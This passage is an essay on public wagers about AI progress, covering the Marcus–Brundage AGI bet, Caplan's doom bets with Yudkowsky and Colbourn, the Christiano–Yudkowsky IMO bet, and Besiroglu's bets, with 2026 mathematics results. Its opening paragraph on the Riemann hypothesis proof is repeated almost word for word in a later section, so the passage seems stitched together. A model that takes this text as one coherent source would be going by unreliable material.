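AI has since written formal proofs of its own. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open math questions, all verified by formal proof checkers. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, according to Aaronson's *The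 stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its main library verified it. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to his *AI #196* (2026).

This work differs from the 20-paper test in task 10 because the AI was working on arguments it had found or helped to find. Task 10 requires it to translate other people's proofs, from papers the judges will pick, with no failures. Alpöge may also have put in more than ten person-weeks, though task 10 does not forbid human help as tasks 7 to 9 do. Still, systems that can write a correct formal proof of this size could very likely handle 20 ordinary papers whose background mathematics is already in the proof libraries.

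AI has probably also succeeded at Task 2, on novels, but the evidence is thinner. Taylor judged that AI could perhaps do it by the end of 2025, but could not do four of the ten tasks. Marcus had predicted as much in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, and in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* he noted that no system had solved more than four, "or maybe any". Nobody seems to have run a public test with new novels and an agreed standard for "reliably".

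### Discoveries and games: disputed

Task 9 has become the most interesting item on the list. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a known open problem in mathematics (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The communities that maintain Lean and its main library verified it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

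Few people would deny that this work is of the highest caliber, but the bet also requires "little or no human involvement". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the AI extensively over several months. Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

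The judges will also have to decide what "paradigm-shifting" means. Marcus points out that the original write-up was 250,000 pages long and that mathematicians had not yet drawn general lessons from it. Häggström thinks the autumn of 2026 brought a revolution unparalleled in the history of mathematics. A proof can matter enormously because of the question it settles or because of the new ideas it contains, and the terms of the bet do not specify which counts.

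The evidence on task 4, video games, is mixed. Planned Obsolescence reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after months of play, and that its successor Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours, perhaps not far from what a ten-year-old would need. Both games are old and have many guides online, so the newer *Slay the Spire 2* is a better test. AI agents won six of ten runs of that game at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher, even with software designed for it. A judge might accept this as learning "the basics", but the task covers almost any new game and also includes original puzzles.

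### Six tasks without a good test

The other six tasks lack an agreed test. For the movie task, even the correct answers can be unclear. When a reader asked about films that leave a question open, Marcus replied that a great answer would say "hard to say" and give considerations on each side, but he added that he is not a judge.

Another reader noticed that the legal task does not say how many briefs a system must write. Any system can write one brief without inventing a case, so the judges would have to choose how many briefs to examine and how many errors to allow. A system with a low error rate could pass or fail depending on the sample. The obituary task has the same problem. Marcus still regards fabrication as a central weakness of these models.

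The coding task includes the word "reliably" but does not specify a kind of program. Ten thousand lines of a compiler are much harder to write than ten thousand lines of a simple website. Testing can find bugs but cannot prove that none remain. Hardly any human programmer writes that much code without a mistake on the first try, and the task becomes far easier if the AI may test and fix its work before handing it over, as people do.

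One reader proposed a blind comparison for books and screenplays. Judges would read unfamiliar texts, some by AI and some by prizewinners, and the AI would pass if they grouped its work with the winners'. This seems workable, but there is no sign that anyone has tried it for the bet. The limited evidence points against Brundage. *Hurtling through 2026*, which predicts very fast progress in general, still called AI agents' writing poor in August and judged that AI clearly could not yet turn a short prompt into a text adventure game as good as the best human ones.

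If AI fails both writing tasks, Brundage can win only if it completes all eight of the others, including the discovery task. The bet could then depend on the dispute over how much Alpöge contributed, or on a dispute over a similar result in 2027.

### Does success in mathematics show generality?

A basket of tasks is supposed to stop one spectacular ability from counting as general intelligence. Marcus (2026) raised this worry about OpenAI's October results in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*. He wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI, or might only combine Lean with artificial training data in a field where a computer can verify the answers, "with no generality whatsoever". He thought outsiders could not tell which was true because OpenAI had not disclosed the method or the failure rate.

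The state of the ten tasks partly fits this suspicion. AI has done best where a computer can check the result, and there is no comparable check for whether an obituary is engaging. However, success is also easiest to demonstrate where a computer can check it, so AI might look weaker at writing partly because nobody has a convincing way to measure how well it writes. Planned Obsolescence makes a related point about its own forecasts, which were skewed toward tasks that are easy to specify and therefore easier for AI.

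### Where the bets stand

Marcus and Brundage do not seem to have announced any judges, and Brundage does not appear to have commented publicly on the bet in 2026. In a 2025 remark that Taylor collected, Brundage still expected something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. Marcus predicted at the end of 2025 that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Forecasters have favored Marcus. In January 2025 Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83 percent chance, based on 54 forecasters. In June 2026 traders on Manifold put Brundage's chance at 25 percent, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. At that probability, Brundage would lose $14,500 on average, ignoring the pledge.

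Those traders had not seen that autumn's AI results in mathematics. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI could surely do eight of these ten tasks, so the estimates imply that Brundage has a much better chance than Manifold gave him, though not necessarily the 91 percent he needs.

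The offer that Musk ignored in 2022 would look better for the side betting on AI. Novels and formalization are on its shorter list of five tasks, so that side would need only one more from movies, code and cooking, as long as a single system could do all three. It would also have two more years. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance that AI would manage at least three of the five before 2030.

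## 2017 to 2026: Turning claims about AI into terms that can be judged

Marcus and Brundage tried to define AGI with ten tasks and a panel of judges. Other bets on AI have had simpler terms but different difficulties. Bryan Caplan, for instance, had to find a way to bet with someone who expected the world to end.

### Paying the pessimist first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, has long argued that AI beyond human control is likely to kill everyone. Caplan thought this fanciful. An ordinary bet would not work, because Yudkowsky could not collect if he was right. So Caplan paid him $100 at the start. If AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation (Caplan, 2017).

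*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms, under which Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. That test is easy to apply, but it is much harder to say how pessimistic someone must be to accept the bet.

Let *p* be the chance that AI ends the world by the deadline. Yudkowsky receives $100 for certain and repays $200 only if the world survives, so his expected repayment is (1 − *p*) × $200. If he ignores interest, he breaks even at *p* = 50 percent. But $100 can earn interest for 13 years. At a real interest rate *r* (the rate after inflation), he breaks even when 100 × (1 + *r*)^13 = (1 − *p*) × 200, or

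*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 ÷ 2.

| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of doom |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

At a real interest rate of 5.5 percent, Caplan could have doubled his money without betting, so he calls the deal primarily a bet that real rates will stay below that level.

Even the 35 percent figure is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believes. A pessimist can also borrow from a bank, which he won't have to repay either if the world ends. At 2 percent real interest, a $100 loan would cost him $129 in 2030, a much better deal than Caplan's. But someone who can borrow only at more than 5.5 percent should take Caplan's money even if he expects no catastrophe. Yudkowsky also had a nonfinancial motive. He asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world.

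Caplan has to trust Yudkowsky to pay. At 2 percent interest, Caplan breaks even at a 35 percent chance of doom if Yudkowsky is certain to repay him when the world survives, and at 28 percent if the chance of repayment is 90 percent. If he thinks that chance is below 65 percent, he should refuse the bet even if he is certain the world will survive.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports that he later paid Greg Colbourn $250 for a promise of $500 on the same date. Fewer years remained, so the implied interest rate was higher. With six years left, for example, it would be 12 percent a year after inflation. Few people would borrow at that rate unless they doubted they would have to repay, so Colbourn's acceptance is better evidence of pessimism than Yudkowsky's.

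### Two people who both expected AI to fail

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, were arguing about how suddenly AI would advance. They looked for an event they could both forecast, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which high-school students try to solve six hard problems. Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of winning a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent, which Christiano treated as exactly 16.

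Christiano and Yudkowsky staked only their credibility. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano calculated in advance how much credibility each could win. He used Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds between two forecasters by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the outcome.

- If AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favor.
- If it did not, the ratio would be 0.92 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's favor.

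Christiano expressed these as one bit and about an eighth of a bit, where one bit doubles the odds. Someone who trusted both men equally would become 67 percent confident in Yudkowsky's estimate after a gold medal, or 52 percent confident in Christiano's after a failure. Both men thought failure much more likely, so they expected to learn almost nothing.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached the gold-medal standard, and Christiano accepted the result. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he had noted confusion over whether the wording required the AI to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of that year. The ambiguity hardly mattered because the companies announced their results within days of the contest.

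The two-to-one ratio is modest, and it compares two estimates, not two theories of AI. Christiano first wrote that observers who had trusted the men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. He later moved that claim to a footnote and conceded that a smaller change would be reasonable, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question. One commenter gave AI a 30 percent chance and, when asked why, offered little more than an intuition. By the same formula, that commenter beat Yudkowsky by almost two to one and Christiano by nearly four to one.

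Christiano also said beforehand that a gold medal would teach him little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. He had never worked on proving theorems by machine, few people had invested in it, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He did expect a gold medal to affect his timelines. It might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, which also doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3.

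Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for a more telling bet. Yudkowsky suggested several events that seemed more likely under Christiano's view than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly have won such a bet until the end of the world was close. When the IMO bet was settled, one reader admitted to having lost track of the original disagreement.

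### Seven milestones against short timelines

In April 2022 someone posted on the forum LessWrong that there was a better than 30 percent chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied with a basket bet. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would happen, at even odds by January 1, 2026, and at three to one in their favor by January 1, 2030.

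Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the earlier date, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the later one. Helm-Burger therefore needed a 75 percent chance of winning to break even.

| Milestone | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | Over 80% in every subject | GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in 2023, but some subjects may have been lower |
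| Training run | More than 10^30 calculations, or hardware worth $1 billion, for one model | No ruling; Barnett later saw that the existing trend led there |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | Over 90% without a calculator | Achieved by 2025 |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | Over 80% of the hardest problems solved at the first attempt | Apparently achieved by 2025 |
| IMO | Gold medal | Achieved in July 2025 |
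| Dishwashing robot | Wash, unload and stack dishes at near-human speed with under 1% errors | Not achieved as of 2025 |
| Tesla's self-driving | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not achieved as of 2025 |

Results on MATH and at the IMO were enough for both takers to win before the earlier deadline, but the bet had ended long before that. Barnett conceded in March 2023, although he did not think he had lost yet, saying that any win would probably be on a technicality and would not be interesting. Besiroglu conceded in December, and both men paid.

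In his retrospective, he called it a really bad bet even for someone with fairly long timelines. He had thought MATH was difficult largely because others, including its creators, had said so. When he downloaded the problems, he estimated that about 80 percent were routine. He also realized that the earlier record of only 6.9 percent came from a small, old model. APPS was flawed because a program could pass all its tests without being correct. He had chosen 100,000 miles as a high standard for a car, although most people drive farther than that in their lives. The computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every six months, so another three and a half years would multiply it by 128. Only the dishwashing prediction still looked right to him. On the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he explained more briefly that his timelines were too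 long and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones.

The threshold made these mistakes serious. If two successes out of seven are enough to win, the second-easiest item decides the bet, however hard the dishwashing is. Brundage needs eight out of ten, so his bet depends on the third-hardest item.

Barnett had picked the benchmarks because people who expected a sudden takeoff and people who expected a gradual one could agree that AI would do well on them before AGI arrived. If that is right, continued failure would have been good evidence that AGI was far off, but success is much weaker evidence that it is close, because AI could pass every test and still be unable to do most jobs. Barnett's own forecasts changed accordingly over two years. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically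 transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047.

The physical milestones had the opposite problem. Several commenters thought an AI could become extremely dangerous through software alone while still unable to wash dishes or drive, so failure at these tasks would not have reassured them.

### A loser who was also the judge

Besiroglu's next bet was on fast progress. In March 2025 he bet Daniel Litt that by March 2030 AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals. Under the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), the AI must do the research autonomously, without detailed mathematical guidance, on a computing budget of $100,000 per paper. Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, so he needed a 25 percent chance of winning to break even.

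No benchmark measures whether a paper is good enough for the *Annals*, and journal referees take a long time to decide, so the two men made Litt the judge. This gave him a conflict of interest, which he tried to offset by promising to favor Besiroglu if the result was unclear. He said the ability had to be repeatable, but agreed that a single autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis would be enough.

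Litt changed his mind in stages. After the 2025 IMO results, he still thought AI would obviously not prove the Riemann hypothesis soon (quoted in Willison 2025). IMO contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years.

A test called First Proof was closer to research. Mathematicians chose ten results they had proved but not yet published and gave AI companies a week to prove them. OpenAI's model seems to have proved five and Google DeepMind's six, though experts disagreed about one of Google's proofs. Litt told Scientific American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that the models did better than he had expected. He wrote in February, in a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), that he had misjudged even the existing models and now expected to lose the bet.

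On August 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or major progress on, ten long-standing problems. An unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra model found all ten results, which would have cost about $2,000 in total computing at an existing model's prices. Litt called the results "a big deal" and conceded within days.

That $2,000 does not include failed attempts. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that an OpenAI researcher said the company had tried other major problems without success. Levent Alpöge then solved five of the ten within a day using Anthropic's Fable, which was already available. Some of the ability that persuaded Litt therefore existed before August, but not in every earlier model. Henry Yuen, who had worked on one of the ten problems in graduate school,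 had tried GPT-5.5 on it a month earlier without much progress.

On a strict reading, Besiroglu had not won. OpenAI listed results in eight areas, none of them number theory, and people had helped prepare the manuscripts. Litt told Be Giant that the event "still has not happened" but that he expected it very soon. The models did excellent work in a small part of mathematics, using their enormous knowledge to make up for skills they lacked, whereas Litt had once assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them.

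Litt's concession looked even more justified in November, when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035, according to a remark by Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes. Alpöge's involvement might have kept the proof from counting as autonomous, but Litt had already conceded, so he did not have to decide whether it did.

### Is it worth betting on AI?

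Defenders of betting say it forces people to be precise. Barnett's experience supports them, if awkwardly, because he examined the MATH problems only after he had money at risk. Critics can reply that he should have looked first, and that his offer misled readers in the meantime. Some complained that the post looked like a case against short timelines but contained no argument. Barnett answered that people would make fewer bets if every bet had to come with an argument.

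He also wanted to ask why people making radical claims didn't bet on them. After his retrospective, one reader wondered whether the small number of takers showed that people did not believe what they said about short timelines. This inference is weak. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30 percent chance could sensibly refuse a bet that required a 75 percent chance of two milestones, even if the milestones were easier to reach. People who expect a catastrophe also have little use for winnings afterward. Caplan's prepayment solves that problem, but a pessimist might still be able to borrow more cheaply elsewhere. Simon's refusal of the second bet and Musk's silence also have several possible explanations. A refusal is more informative if the critic has offered a range of odds and let the other person choose the measure, as Simon did in 1980.

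The stakes are usually too small to matter financially. Helm-Burger said the money would hardly affect his life and that he wanted to show he took his beliefs seriously. Barnett worried more about his credibility than about the $500. Reputation can therefore partly replace money as an incentive, at least among people who will remember the bet.

Some bettors risk more. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager between three people who expect very fast growth, including the philosopher William MacAskill, and two who do not, including the economist Benjamin Moll. The first group staked $60,000 against the second group's $240,000 that US real GDP per person will rise at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. The first group would break even on average if the chance of this were 20 percent. Even with $300,000 at stake, the groups' estimates may not differ much, since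 the first could put the chance at 25 percent and the second at 15.

Winning a bet does not necessarily persuade anyone, either. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a bettor asked how to turn a win into "people actually updating". Christiano gave the best answer, which was to publish in advance what he would conclude from each result. He also wanted more bets. An undecided onlooker would need five independent results, each twice as likely under one person's estimates as under the other's, and all favoring the same person, to become more than 95 percent confident in that person's estimates.

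The most serious objection to exact terms is that they can miss the real question. The public IMO challenge, for example, required the AI to be open-source, a condition Yudkowsky called a "foolish little real-world obstacle" because it had nothing to do with ability. He and Christiano noticed this in time to drop the condition, but Barnett discovered the faults in MATH and APPS only after people had accepted his terms.

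Broad criteria avoid this problem, but they require a judge whom both sides trust. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay $5,000 if AI transforms the world economy by the end of 2044. Caplan will judge the outcome, but he only has to find it "plausible" that one of the conditions was met, and he must consider actual economic output rather than the official figure. Like Litt, he is judging a bet he could lose and has accepted a standard that favors his opponent in close cases. Such bets are harder for outsiders to forecast, because they must predict the judge's decision as well as AI progress. In April 2026, two months after Litt said he expected to lose, traders on Manifold still gave Besiroglu only a 63 percent chance of winning.

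Narrow tests are better when the parties do not trust each other or the stakes are large, as long as someone has checked the test for faults like those in APPS. Few people would let an opponent decide who gets $240,000. An official growth figure may not reflect much of what AI does, but neither side can change it to win.
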